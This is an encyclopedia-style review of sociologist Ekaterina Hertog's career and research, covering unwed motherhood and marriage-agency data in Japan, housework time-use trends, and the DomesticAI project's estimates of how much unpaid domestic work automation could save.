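# Ekaterina Hertog's career and research, from the Japanese family to AI in the home

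## Training and appointments

Ekaterina Hertog is a sociologist at the University of Oxford, where she has been Associate Professor in AI and Society since March 2022. She studies who marries, who has children and on what terms, and who does the cooking, cleaning and caring at home. Since about 2020, she has also studied how much of that work machines could take over. Most of her earlier studies deal with Japan. Her later ones compare Japan with the United Kingdom and also cover the apps, monitors and robots that families in several countries now use for care.

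Wadham College's staff profile, *Ekaterina Hertog*, places her research at the intersection of family sociology and digital sociology. Family sociology is the study of how people form, run and leave families, and of the norms and inequalities that shape this. Digital sociology is the study of how digital technologies and social life change each other.

Much of Hertog's research concerns unpaid domestic work, the housework and care that people do without pay but could in principle hand to a paid worker or replace with something bought. Researchers call this test the third-party criterion. Cooking dinner meets it because a cook or a takeaway could supply the meal, but eating dinner doesn't because nobody can eat it for someone else. Payrolls don't record unpaid work, so researchers measure it with time-use diaries, in which survey participants write down what they did through a day. Researchers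 can then add up the minutes that a husband and a wife each spent on ironing or childcare, and compare them across couples, decades or countries.

### Moscow, Japan and the Oxford doctorate

Hertog trained as a linguist before she took up sociology. The fullest record of her education and posts is a CV from March 2022, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Ekaterina Hertog*. She studied at the Institute of Asian and African Studies at Moscow State University from 1996 to 2002, earning an MA in Japanese linguistics with honours. She then took two sociology degrees at Oxford, a one-year MSc (2002–03) and a DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD (2003–06). Short profiles often leave Moscow out, so a reader could easily conclude that she learned about Japan as an Oxford sociologist.

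Hertog explains the switch in *Ekaterina Hertog*, an undated first-person profile on Oxford Sparks, the university's science outreach site. She loved a year she spent in Japan, but it left her "perpetually puzzled" by how her friends there made large decisions, such as what to study, where to work and whom to date. She went to Oxford to find out what part social structures play in such choices. She does not date the year, but by her account it came before the MSc, so it was no later than 2002.

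Her doctoral thesis examined one such decision, that of Japanese women to have a child without marrying, and she later turned it into a book. The Nissan Institute, Oxford's centre for Japanese studies, lists the thesis under 2006 among completed doctorates, but omits the word "Lone" that comes before "Unwed Mother" in the CV's version of the title.

A Clarendon Bursary, from Oxford's own scholarship scheme, covered Hertog's university and college fees for all three years of her doctorate, and a Sasakawa Fund scholarship added £5,000 a year. A Japan Foundation fellowship of £19,000 for 2004–05 funded her fieldwork. She turned down a Canon Foundation scholarship of £16,000 in the same period. In 2006 a Sasakawa travel grant of £2,000 paid for a return visit to do follow-up research on single mothers.

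### Posts in Japanese studies

In 2005, before she had her doctorate, Hertog became Okinaga Junior Research Fellow in Japanese Studies at Wadham College, a three-year position for an early-career researcher. While in this post, she began a second line of research, on how people in Japan look for a spouse. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a government research funder, supported the fieldwork in 2007–08 with a postdoctoral fellowship worth £16,000.

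Hertog then held her longest appointment so far, as Career Development Fellow in the Sociology of Japanese Society from 2008 to 2016. Oxford's Department of Sociology and its School of Interdisciplinary Area Studies shared the post, which was as much a teaching position as a research one. Until 2015 she also sat on the governing body of St Antony's, a graduate college. According to her Oxford Internet Institute CV, she taught on the graduate course in qualitative methods and an undergraduate course in sociological theory throughout the fellowship. She also taught an introduction to Japanese society until 2011, and then ran a graduate course on the sociology of Japan. She chaired the Nissan Institute's examiners for two years, helped run its seminar series and edited its newsletter. From 2014 she handled the university's nominations for the Sasakawa studentships, which share a name with the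 scholarship that had helped support her as a student.

Hertog's research grants in these years were small and mostly paid for assistants, seminars and workshops. The largest during the fellowship were three awards of £7,500 each, one from the British Academy and two from the university's John Fell Fund. In 2009 Hertog won the Daiwa Prize for the best article by an early-career scholar in the journal *Japan Forum*.

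Every post Hertog held until 2016 had Japan in its title, as did her associate fellowship at the Nissan Institute from 2016 to 2018. Her first post without Japan in the title was a second associate fellowship, in 2017–18, at the Centre for Time Use Research, an Oxford group that works with diary data. In 2018 she became a research fellow on GenTime, a Department of Sociology project on gender and time use in East Asia. By then she had shifted her focus from how families form to how their members divide up the day, and had widened it from Japan to East Asia.

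### From time use to AI

Hertog leads the UK side of DomesticAI, the project that brought artificial intelligence into her work. It started in 2020, two years before the AI professorship. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council and the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded it with a joint grant of £500,000 over three years to study how AI could affect unpaid domestic work in the two countries. The next largest award on her CV is £20,000, for a facility to give researchers access to Japanese data, on which she was a co-investigator. Before DomesticAI, she had spent a decade raising a few thousand pounds at a time. Some of the difference reflects the kind of grant, since a three-year binational project has to pay for a team.

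For nearly two years, Hertog worked on the family and on AI in the home at the same time. Demographic Research's biography from this period, *Ekaterina Hertog*, gives a sociology department address and lists her as both leader of DomesticAI and research fellow at GenTime. The GenTime fellowship ended in December 2021, according to her University of Oxford expert page, *Professor Ekaterina Hertog*. In November 2021 she spoke at the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation about married couples who live with older parents, at the Ashmolean Museum about the future of unpaid work, and on a British Academy panel about working with artificial intelligence. That year she also won £10,000 to study attitudes to automation across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a share in a £10,000 grant to study the agenda of educational technology companies.

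Hertog was also writing about the subject for general readers. In *If robots steal our jobs will they also take out our trash*, a post for the British Academy, she and Helena Hollis weighed worries about data collection in people's homes against the prospect of fewer tedious chores. Hollis had worked on an Academy project about AI and employment. Hertog signed the piece as a research fellow in sociology.

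Hertog had turned to AI before her title changed, but she was not an established AI scholar when Oxford hired her. When she took up the post, the publication list on her CV, which runs into 2022, contained no article on AI, only work on marriage, childbearing, housework and time use. The first DomesticAI findings were circulating as preprints and were published in a journal later. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), with Hertog as third author, reported experts' forecasts of how far machines could take over household tasks.

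Hertog briefly explains this change of direction in the Oxford Sparks profile. She writes that her interest in domestic technology stems from her work on gender inequality and the division of household labour, and that looking at digital technology in the home "seemed like a natural next step". She thought new technology might reduce the inequality in housework, but feared it might also widen social and economic gaps and erode privacy at home. This account is retrospective, and people tend to see their careers as more orderly in hindsight, but the dates support it fairly well. She had spent years measuring how many minutes a day people spend cooking and cleaning, which gave her most of what she needed to study how many of those minutes a machine could save. She had also worked with digital records before, using data from a large Japanese matchmaking company in her research on marriage. She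 does not say in the profile whether she would have turned to AI in 2020 without a joint British and Japanese grant to apply for.

### One post in two institutes

The Oxford Internet Institute announced Hertog's appointment on 10 February 2022 in *Associate Professor of AI & Society appointed* (2022). The Institute and the Faculty of Philosophy appointed her jointly, and she started on 1 March.

The Oxford Internet Institute is a full department of the University of Oxford, with its own faculty and degrees. According to the institute's *Our History*, the idea came in the late 1990s from Andrew Graham, who was about to become Master of Balliol College, and the member of parliament Derek Wyatt. The department opened in 2001 with a gift from the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Stephanie Shirley, and England's higher education funding council matched the gift. The department specialises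 in the social science of the internet. The institute's *About* reports around 80 master's graduates and seven doctoral graduates a year.

The Institute for Ethics in AI is much younger and belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, which explains the faculty's part in the appointment. A donation from the American financier Stephen A. Schwarzman made it possible. The university announced the institute in June 2019 and launched it in February 2021, according to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, so it was barely a year old when Hertog arrived. Philosophers helped to build medical ethics some forty years ago, and the institute set out to do something similar for AI, together with lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists, according to its *About the Institute*.

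Oxford academics usually belong to a college as well as a department. Hertog's post came with a senior research fellowship at Wadham College, where she had been a junior fellow from 2005 to 2008. She also joined its governing body, the group of fellows who run the college.

Victoria Nash, then director of the Oxford Internet Institute, welcomed Hertog as a good fit with colleagues and students who already worked on AI, gender and labour. John Tasioulas, then director of the Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed what a social scientist would add to a group anchored in philosophy. In *Institute team*, the latter institute's staff list from August 2026, the professors, associate professors and lecturers below the management team are still mostly philosophers, with four philosophers, a lawyer and Hertog.

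The Oxford Internet Institute moved in autumn 2025 from three buildings on St Giles into the new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). The Institute for Ethics in AI also has its headquarters there, so the two institutes that share Hertog's post are now in the same building. Nash's term as director of the Oxford Internet Institute ended in December 2025, and Scott Hale took over in January 2026. Edward Harcourt now directs the Institute for Ethics in AI.

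Hertog's position has not changed since 2022. She was still Associate Professor in AI and Society in February 2026, when Wadham College's *The Digital Lives of Care-experienced Children* introduced a new project she leads, and in March, when *Digital care tech's double edge* (Hertog, Shi and Rodel, 2026) presented a review of technology in family care. The August staff list gives the same title and joint arrangement. Oxford's web pages call her "Dr" in some places and "Professor" in others, but this is loose usage, not a sign of a promotion. The Institute for Ethics in AI has meanwhile made her subject one of its research areas, and its *AI, society and the family* lists her first.

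### Teaching and supervision

Hertog has mostly taught research methods. She first taught qualitative methods to Oxford's graduate sociologists in 2008, and in 2020–21 she returned to help redesign the course for online teaching during the pandemic. At the Oxford Internet Institute, she and Greg Taylor teach *Digital Social Research*, the methods course that all MSc and doctoral students must take in the autumn term. Its weekly topics include surveys, interviews, experiments, ethnography, discourse analysis and research ethics, and students learn to judge whether a study's evidence supports its claims.

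Her second course, an MSc option taught with Ewan Soubutts in the winter term, is closer to her own training. The first half covers interviewing, including practice with digital tools. In the second half, students learn to analyse their data by building categories, coding the material (labelling passages by theme) and writing up the results. One stated aim of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Qualitative Interviewing and Data Analysis* is for students to understand how qualitative data can be used to criticise quantitative research. Hertog has used both kinds of data, with interviews for her doctorate and large diary surveys later.

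She also supervises doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute. She and Rebecca Eynon, a professor who studies learning and digital exclusion, supervise a thesis on people who choose to disconnect from digital technology when nearly everyone around them is online.

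## Research on unwed motherhood and marriage in Japan

Three years after finishing her doctoral thesis, *Making the Choice to Become a Lone Unwed Mother in Contemporary Japan*, Hertog published her book on the subject. She then studied how people in Japan find a spouse.

### Why so few births outside marriage

In the later twentieth century, people in Japan and in Western countries began to marry later and divorce more often. Births outside marriage rose in the West, but in Japan they stayed at or below about 2 per cent of all births from the 1950s into the 2000s. In *Tough Choices*, Hertog (2009) set out to explain why.

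Hertog interviewed 68 unwed mothers between June 2004 and May 2005, and 12 divorced mothers for comparison. Five of the 68 had previously married and divorced, but had their child outside marriage. Researchers can't easily tell unwed mothers from other single mothers unless the women identify themselves. *Intergenerational Negotiations of Non-marital Pregnancies in Contemporary Japan*, a 2016 chapter based on the same interviews, describes how she found the 68. She reached 41 through notices on the websites of two campaign groups and a single mothers' chat room. Activists introduced her to 11 more, who led her to another four, and she met the remaining 12 in welfare homes for single mothers.

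The sample was varied but not representative. About 44 per cent of the women worked full time, compared with 23.6 per cent of unwed mothers in a national survey. Nearly 18 per cent lived in welfare homes, though these housed only about 4,000 of Japan's 1.5 million single-mother families. Two of the campaign groups existed to fight discrimination against children born outside marriage, so some of the women had probably thought about the law more than most.

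The women earned 2.7 million yen a year on average, about $24,500, and welfare provision is thin. Hertog accepts that such hardship discourages women from having children outside marriage, but doubts that it explains why these births are so rare. Employers and welfare offices treat divorced and unwed mothers almost identically, yet the number of divorced mothers rose sharply. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a woman considering divorce weighs poverty against staying in a bad marriage, while a pregnant single woman weighs it against marrying or having an abortion.

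The law is another possible explanation for the rarity of births outside marriage. Japan's family register, the *koseki*, records parents and children as one unit and shows whether a daughter gave birth before marrying. Employers and prospective in-laws could once consult it fairly easily, so one such birth could harm the whole family's prospects. The state later enforced confidentiality and cut some of the detail, but births outside marriage did not become common. In 2013, after Hertog's book came out, Japan's Supreme Court struck down the rule that gave a child born outside marriage half the inheritance of a legitimate sibling, and parliament repealed it that December. In 2020 births outside marriage still made up only about 2.4 per cent of all births. This fits Hertog's argument, though inheritance was probably never the main worry of a woman deciding whether to continue a pregnancy.

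Hertog puts most weight on norms, above all the belief that a child needs two parents, which the unwed mothers largely shared. Her 2008 article in the journal *Japan Forum* has a quotation as its title, "The worst abuse against a child is the absence of a parent". Divorced mothers escape much of the blame because they at least tried to give the child a father. One interviewee, Haruko, had a cousin whose husband had left her for another woman. Relatives spoke of the cousin as if she had been in a traffic accident, but held that Haruko had chosen her own situation. In 2009, Hertog won the £1,000 Daiwa Prize for an article in *Japan Forum*.

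In an opinion piece for *The Spectator*, James Bartholomew presented the Japanese system as a moral one that challenges the way the West lives. He acknowledged that Hertog had supplied much of his material but not his conclusions. Allison Alexy, who reviewed Hertog's work for the academic journal *Contemporary Sociology*, was convinced by her argument that norms matter more than law and money.

The influence of social norms is hard to separate from that of money, however. In the 2016 chapter, Hertog describes how women's parents pressed them to marry or have an abortion, and 31 of the 68 women did not dare tell their parents about the pregnancy until an abortion was no longer legal. Two of the 12 divorced mothers had married only because their parents arranged it. In one case, the child's father had just married someone else. After the pregnant woman's mother confronted him, he divorced his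 wife and married the daughter, then divorced her once the baby was born and remarried his first wife.

Parents had this power partly because their daughters needed them. About 40 per cent of the unwed mothers relied heavily on their parents' help. In a national survey of families with five-year-olds, 55.3 per cent of never-married mothers lived with their parents, compared with 20 per cent of two-parent families. One interviewee said employers always asked who would look after her child in an emergency. Better pay or childcare would make it easier for these women to defy their parents, so the economic explanation may be stronger than the comparison with divorce suggests.

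### Marriage, abortion or a child alone

Few Japanese people have a child outside marriage, but many say they would not object to it. In a 2005 survey, 41.2 per cent of Japanese respondents approved or rather approved of such births, compared with 54.7 per cent of Americans, yet the American rate of births outside marriage was about 20 times higher. Disapproval alone could hardly explain so large a difference. In *Marriage, Abortion, or Unwed Motherhood?* (2011), Hertog and Miho Iwasawa, who worked at Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, therefore looked at what else a pregnant single woman could do and how she ranked the options.

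They first estimated how premarital pregnancies ended among women aged 15 to 29 in the early 2000s. In Japan, more than half ended in abortion, 38 per cent in a birth within marriage and 4 per cent in a birth outside it. In the United States, about a third ended in abortion, almost half in a birth outside marriage, and fewer than a tenth led to a shotgun wedding. The last figure is rough because the American data stopped in 1994 and the researchers assumed no change afterwards.

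To explain the difference, they combined Hertog's 68 interviews with the 2005 survey, which the Japanese government had run with 1,115 people in Japan and 1,000 in the United States, all aged 20 to 49. For the views of American unwed mothers they relied on *Promises I Can Keep* (2005), Kathryn Edin and Maria Kefalas's study of low-income women. The women surveyed in the two countries gave very different answers:

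| Women's answers, 2005 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An unmarried couple expecting a child should marry before or at the birth | 72.1% | 34.5% |
| They have no need to marry | 23.5% | 55.7% |
| A woman with an unwanted pregnancy should give birth whatever the reasons | 12.2% | 29.0% |
| Abortion is acceptable in serious economic hardship, as well as for health | 36.6% | 5.1% |
| Abortion is acceptable as a woman's right | 13.7% | 35.0% |

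Hertog and Iwasawa drew up two rankings from this evidence. A typical Japanese woman prefers almost any marriage to an abortion, and an abortion to raising a child alone. Many American women prefer a good marriage to having the child alone, but would rather have the child alone than go through a failed marriage or an abortion. Japanese women's higher ranking of marriage isn't explained by greater expectations of happiness, since only half of them thought married people were happier than single people, compared with 67.2 per cent of American women.

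Mieko, a systems engineer with a three-year-old, would have married her child's father if he had cleared his heavy debts, even though he had borrowed much of her savings without repaying her and had concealed both a wife and an affair. Only six of the 68 women had turned down an offer of marriage. The other 62 received no offer, in about half of the cases because the man was already married.

Hertog and Iwasawa argue that their unusual sample strengthens their conclusion. Women who had a child alone ought to be the least inclined to choose marriage or abortion, so if even they ranked both options above single motherhood, other Japanese women surely would too. The argument is weaker for marriage than for abortion, because all of these women had rejected abortion but most never had the chance to reject marriage. Their willingness to marry was hypothetical, and many were recalling it years later.

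The American interviews are also hard to compare with the Japanese ones, because the American women were all poor while the Japanese women came from every class. The national survey helps with this, since it shows the same gap in attitudes to marriage across whole populations. It is less helpful on abortion, because it had questions only about unwanted pregnancies in general, not about a single woman who cannot marry the father.

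If the rankings are right, better jobs, welfare and legal treatment for unwed mothers would not quickly lead many more women to become unwed mothers. Hertog and Iwasawa also expected that if men became less willing to marry pregnant girlfriends, more women would have abortions and the Japanese birth rate would fall further. They had little evidence on men's views and called for research on the subject.

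### What a matchmaking agency's records reveal

Few births in Japan occur outside marriage, so the number of children depends heavily on how many people marry. The share of women aged 35 to 39 who had never married rose from 5.3 per cent in 1975 to 23.9 per cent in 2015, though close to 90 per cent of young adults still said they wanted to marry. *Singlehood in contemporary Japan* (Brinton, Mun and Hertog, 2021) examines whether what single people want from a partner helps explain this. Mary Brinton is a sociologist at Harvard, and Eunmi Mun works on labour and employment at the University of Illinois.

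The data came from O-net, one of Japan's largest marriage agencies, which gave Hertog a log of its members' requests for dates and the replies. Her fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science supported the work. In 2009 the British Academy, Oxford's John Fell Fund and the Japan Foundation Endowment Committee added smaller grants. According to Hertog's CV, her funding for marriage-market research in those years totalled about £33,400.

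Such records have two advantages over older methods. First, people may give the survey answer that sounds best, but accepting a date at this agency limited a member's other options. Once both sides confirmed, neither could send or receive other requests until they ended the relationship. Second, researchers can separate a person's appeal from their eagerness to marry. An eldest son, for example, may put women off because his wife might have to live with his parents, but those parents may also push him to search harder. Marriage statistics combine the two effects, whereas a log of replies lets researchers measure the first separately.

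The sociologist Wei-hsin Yu and Hertog used the log to study this kind of family trait in *Family Characteristics and Mate Selection* (2018). They analysed about 136,000 requests to 9,279 men and 406,000 requests to 11,954 women. Men accepted 30.9 per cent and women 11.6 per cent. Each request came with a detailed profile of the sender's family, which the agency had checked against the family register. The statistical model compared the same person's replies to different senders, so a member's general choosiness could not distort the results.

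Care of ageing parents in Japan traditionally falls to sons and their wives, so a woman who marries a man without brothers may have more of it to do. The model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds that a woman accepts a man. Having no brothers, for example, contributes 0.28, minus 0.12 for each child in the man's family, including him. In a two-child family this gives 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04, so his odds are about 4 per cent better than those of a man with a brother (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). In a four-child family the sum is −0.20, and his odds are 18 per cent worse. Being firstborn subtracts another 0.11. A firstborn man with three sisters therefore has odds 27 per cent below those of a later-born man from an equally large family that includes a brother.

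Yu and Hertog see two motives in this pattern. People want to avoid heavy care duties, but they also judge families against an ideal, which in Japan is now one boy and one girl. A man with one sister and no brother therefore faces no penalty, although he has nobody to share a son's duties with. Lacking a brother does count against a man from a large family, because the family's size suggests traditional parents.

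Yu and Hertog also write that the combined penalty falls especially on men, but their coefficients only partly support this. Being firstborn lowers men's odds more than women's. Having no brothers in a large family is estimated to lower women's odds slightly more than men's, though the difference could be due to chance. On the same calculation, a firstborn woman with three sisters has odds 31 per cent lower.

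Other family ties also mattered. Having a child from an earlier relationship cut a woman's odds of being accepted by a man by 65 per cent, but a man's odds of being accepted by a woman by only 21 per cent. Women's odds of accepting a man were also 30 per cent lower if he lived with one to three relatives than if he lived alone. Members mostly wanted the same family traits in a partner whatever their own family was like, so people with heavy family obligations could not rely on others in the same position to be more accepting. Yu and Hertog suggest that some of these people would find it easier to marry if the state took over more elder care.

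In the 2021 study, Brinton and colleagues used the records from 2006 and 2007 to track preferences for income, education and age as the search went on. They considered the economist Gary Becker's theory that husbands and wives specialise, which makes a man's earnings matter more than a woman's, and the sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer's theory that men value a wife's earnings more as their own jobs become less secure.

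The results fit a mixture of the two. Women strongly preferred men who earned more than they did, and this preference did not change over the two years. Men approached women earning 2 to 3 million yen a year most often and those earning over 8 million least often. Yet men were more likely to accept approaches from highly paid women than from women with low incomes. The researchers also drew on 2012 interviews with 30 highly educated single people. Many of the men wanted a wife who earned something, but all of them treated her pay as a supplement to their own.

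The evidence that women relax their standards is weaker. At first their odds of accepting a less educated man were about 60 per cent lower than for a man with the same education, and this gap narrowed to about 50 per cent over time. Brinton and colleagues extrapolated that the gap would take seven and a half years to close. But the change disappeared when they looked only at women who had joined during the two years. They concluded that women adjust only after a long search. Alternatively, women who stay with an agency for years may have cared less about education from the start. The model allows for differences in how readily women accept men in general, but not in how much they care about a man's education.

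The records also leave out many single people. The agency served only people seeking a heterosexual marriage, and it required men to have a regular income. Its male members earned an average of 6 million yen a year, compared with 3.3 million for single men in a national survey. About 46 per cent of the men in that survey earned less than 3 million yen, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the agency's men. Low-paid men have particular trouble marrying in Japan, and Hertog discussed their prospects in a talk that the University of Oxford released as a podcast in 2014. All but two of the 30 people interviewed in 2012 said they intended to marry. The other two were men in insecure jobs who doubted they could support a family.

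## Time-use research and the DomesticAI project

### How slowly housework has shifted

Until 2021, Hertog worked on GenTime, an Oxford project led by the sociologist Man-Yee Kan. The European Research Council funds the project with just under €2 million from October 2018 to January 2027, according to the European Union's grant record on CORDIS, *Temporal structures of gender inequalities in Asian and Western welfare regimes*. Earlier comparisons of how men and women spend their time drew mostly on Western countries. According to the same record, Kan's team recoded 17 surveys from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan into 70 common activities so that researchers can compare them with Western time-use diaries.

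*Revisiting the gender revolution* (Kan et al., 2022), which Hertog co-authored, compared four East Asian societies with 12 Western countries between 1985 and 2016. In all 16, women did between 30 minutes and two hours more total work a day than men, counting both paid and unpaid work. In several countries, the gaps had stopped closing in the most recent decade. In the University of Oxford's *Gender and Time Use*, Kan notes that the extra work men have taken on at home tends to be DIY or gardening, not cooking or cleaning.

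The housework gap between husbands and wives in Japan is still closing, but very slowly. *Education and the Gender Division of Labor in Japan* (Hertog 2025) compared married people aged 20 to 59 across six waves of the national diary survey. Wives' housework fell from 283 minutes a day in 1991 to 246 in 2016, while husbands' rose from 15 to 28. The wives' share fell from 97 to 93 per cent. Husbands' extra 13 minutes offset about a third of the wives' reduction, and at that pace the remaining gap would take roughly another century to close. University-educated wives cut their housework most, from 299 to 230 minutes. But mothers of children under six increased their childcare from 195 to 227 minutes a day, and fathers from 19 to 43.

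During those 25 years far more Japanese women went to university, and the government expanded parental leave and nursery places, but men took on little more of the housework.

### DomesticAI and the job forecasts behind it

According to DomesticAI's *About the Project*, the project aimed to estimate how much time new gadgets and apps could free from housework and care, and to find out how willing people are to bring them into their homes. The £500,000 joint British and Japanese grant funded the project, which the Oxford Internet Institute dates from January 2020 to December 2022.

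Hertog's Oxford colleagues on the DomesticAI team were Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist, and Lulu Shi, a sociologist of technology, education and work. Nobuko Nagase, a labour economist then at Ochanomizu University in Tokyo, led the Japanese side. Her co-authors in Japan included the population researcher Setsuya Fukuda, Yuji Ohta of Ochanomizu, and Rikiya Matsukura of Nihon University.

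The project's two main papers start from a famous forecast about paid jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, also at Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". Machine-learning researchers had read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled 37 as fully automatable and 33 as not automatable. An algorithm trained on these labels then estimated the probability of full automation for another 632 occupations. Nomura Research Institute worked with Frey and Osborne to repeat the exercise for Japan and estimated that 49 per cent of the workforce was in high-risk jobs. The UK's Office for National Statistics used a method based on the tasks within each job, and put only 7.4 per cent of workers in England in high-risk jobs.

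Lehdonvirta and colleagues criticise Frey and Osborne for treating the labels as objective truth. Frey and Osborne gave more than three pages to their algorithm but described the labelling only in passing. Most people would label a photograph of a street sign the same way, but whether a machine could do a job is a matter of opinion. Many later studies reused the same opinions. Osborne commented on a draft of this critique.

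### What 65 experts expected

Lehdonvirta and colleagues treated the question as a forecast and ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. They identified 285 people in the UK and Japan who worked on AI in universities, corporate research or business, and made a particular effort to find women. Sixty-five took part, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, according to the University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*.

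The survey ran in three rounds between September 2020 and June 2021. The researchers first interviewed ten of the experts to settle the questions and a list of 17 tasks. All the experts then estimated what percentage of the time people currently spend on each task could be automated in five years and in ten. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasoning. In the last round everyone saw these explanations with a summary of the results, and 57 of the 65 changed at least one answer. They still disagreed widely, with one expert's ten-year estimates averaging 9 per cent across the tasks and another's averaging 72 per cent.

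On average, the experts thought that 27 per cent of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39 per cent within ten. Their ten-year estimates were highest for grocery shopping, at 59 per cent, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21 per cent. The average was 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for care.

The 39 per cent is an average over tasks, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. In a press release, the university described it as "four in ten hours" of unpaid work, which would be right only if people spent equal time on all 17 tasks.

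The low figures for care are also hard to interpret because they mix what machines could do with what families would allow. The researchers had told the experts to consider only technical feasibility, but most of the written explanations for why care would be automated less cited other concerns, such as privacy, child development and whether parents would accept a machine. One expert expected childcare to be the last thing society would hand over to machines. Lehdonvirta and colleagues take this as evidence that purely technical forecasts of this kind are impossible, because demand influences which machines engineers build.

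Ten-year estimates averaged 42 per cent among experts in the UK and 36 per cent among those in Japan. The paper's discussion puts the British ten-year estimates 33 per cent higher than the Japanese ones, but 42 is about 17 per cent more than 36. The 33 per cent figure matches the five-year averages, which were 32 per cent in the UK and 24 per cent in Japan.

Nearly all of the ten-year difference between the countries comes from the men:

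| Average ten-year estimate | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| Men | 45.6% | 35.3% |

Men are usually more optimistic than women about technology. This was true in the UK sample, but in Japan women were more optimistic. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert positions have hardly any experience of housework, and so see little demand for expensive machines to do it. In the 2016 diary survey, 52 per cent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work, compared with 88 per cent of men in the UK. Nagase called the reversal in Japan alarming, because most AI experts there are men and their low expectations could hold back research. Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2024 Japanese-language article in *The Future of AI Technology and Housework*.

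The explanation is plausible, but the reversal within Japan is small. The men's ten-year average was only about two points below the women's, in a non-random sample of 36 people. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between men and women for the UK but not for Japan. The ten-point gap between British and Japanese men is much larger, though age or type of job could explain some of it. Experts in corporate research and start-ups, for instance, gave lower ten-year estimates (35 per cent) than academics (40) or people on the business side (42).

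### From job scores to hours saved

A month after the Delphi results came out, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023), in *The future of unpaid work*, published an estimate of how many hours automation could save. They matched 19 domestic activities with similar paid occupations and borrowed the occupations' automation scores. Cooking, for example, took the average score of cooks, bakers and pastry chefs. They did this three times, with Frey and Osborne's American scores, Nomura's Japanese scores and the statistics office's English scores. They then applied the scores to weekday diaries from 7,147 people aged 20 to 59 in the two countries, using the formula

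time after automation = time before × (1 − automation score).

On the American scores, cooking gets 0.800, so an hour of it falls to 12 minutes (60 × 0.2). Childcare gets 0.084, so an hour of it still takes 55 minutes. On the English scores, childcare gets 0.558, and the same hour falls to about 27 minutes.

The choice of scores matters a great deal for single tasks, as a comparison with the Delphi forecasts shows. All figures are percentages of time saved:

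| Task | Experts, ten years | American scores | Japanese scores | English scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 46.1 | 80.0 | 45.8 | 61.7 |
| Dish washing | 46.9 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 69.2 |
| Cleaning | 46.2 | 66.0 | 99.5 | 68.1 |
| Caring for an adult | 34.8 | 52.0 | 6.0 | 53.8 |
| Escorting a child | 23.6 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 65.8 |
| Physical childcare | 20.8 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 55.8 |

Escorting a child is the clearest case of a poor match. A parent who takes a five-year-old to school is also looking after the child on the way, and the Delphi experts ranked the task among the hardest to automate. It looks highly automatable because Hertog and colleagues paired it with taxi drivers, chauffeurs, cleaners and maids.

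Over a whole day these differences largely cancel out. On all three sets of scores, automation could save 50 to 60 per cent of the time spent on unpaid work. On an average weekday a Japanese woman would save up to 3.5 hours, a woman in the UK about 3, a man in the UK 1.5 and a Japanese man just under one. Women would save more hours because they do more of the work now. But the percentage saved is similar for both sexes, so women would still do most of the work that remained.

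The American and Japanese scores raise a further problem. A score of 0.800 for cooks means an 80 per cent chance that machines could take over the whole job, not that they could do 80 per cent of the cooking. Hertog and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the two quantities converge over a large number of activities if no single one dominates.

This method works for averages. If cooking has an 80 per cent chance of taking no time and a 20 per cent chance of still taking an hour, the expected time is 12 minutes. The method is slightly conservative, since it ignores any time saved when a job is only partly automated. But actual savings will be close to the average only if the activities succeed or fail more or less independently, and many of them are linked by shared scores. Shopping, using services, household management and miscellaneous housework all use the score for cleaners and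 maids. Four of the five childcare activities use the score for childcare workers, and childcare is about a quarter of women's weekday unpaid work in both countries, so an error in that score would change the estimates for a large part of the day.

The English scores avoid the problem because they estimate the share of each job that machines could do. They give a similar total, which is some reassurance but not independent confirmation, since the statistics office's method also starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. So the estimate of hours saved depends heavily on the same 70 labels that the team had criticised the month before.

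### How many people could take paid work

Hertog and colleagues also estimated how many people outside the labour market could take a job if automation freed enough of their day. They counted someone as a potential full-time worker if automation left them more than eight free hours between 8 am and 8 pm, and as a potential part-time worker if it left them four to eight. Together these groups make up as many as 9.3 per cent of women in Japan and 5.8 per cent in the UK, though most could work only part time. New full-time workers would make up about 2 per cent of working-age women in Japan, or about 616,000 women, and 0.5 per cent in the UK.

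The researchers call these figures an upper bound. They assume that everybody with enough free time would take a job, that every household would adopt the machines whatever they cost, and that a home could automate as efficiently as a business. They also arrange the freed time to leave the longest possible gap in the working day.

The problem with probabilities is more serious for the count of potential workers than for the average hours, because the count depends on thresholds. Suppose a woman spends five daytime hours on tasks with a score of 0.7. The formula credits her with 3.5 freed hours, too few to count as a potential worker. But if the score means a 70 per cent chance that machines take over all of those tasks together, she will probably gain five hours and pass the threshold. With a score of 0.9, the formula makes the opposite error and counts her as a certain part-time worker,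 though she has a one in ten chance of gaining nothing.

Childcare matters most for younger women. On the American and Japanese scores, automation could allow 2 to 4 per cent of Japanese women in their twenties and thirties to take part-time work. On the English scores, which rate childcare as far easier to automate, the figure is 4 to 9 per cent. The Delphi experts gave physical childcare 21 per cent, which is closer to the American score of 8 than to the English score of 56, so their estimate favours the lower figures.

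### Whether people would use the machines

These savings depend on households wanting the technology, so the team surveyed 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in the UK about the 17 Delphi tasks, according to Nihon University's *Data and Methods*. For each task, people said whether they would consider using automation at home if it existed. Those who said yes then said whether they would use it at the lowest price the experts had predicted.

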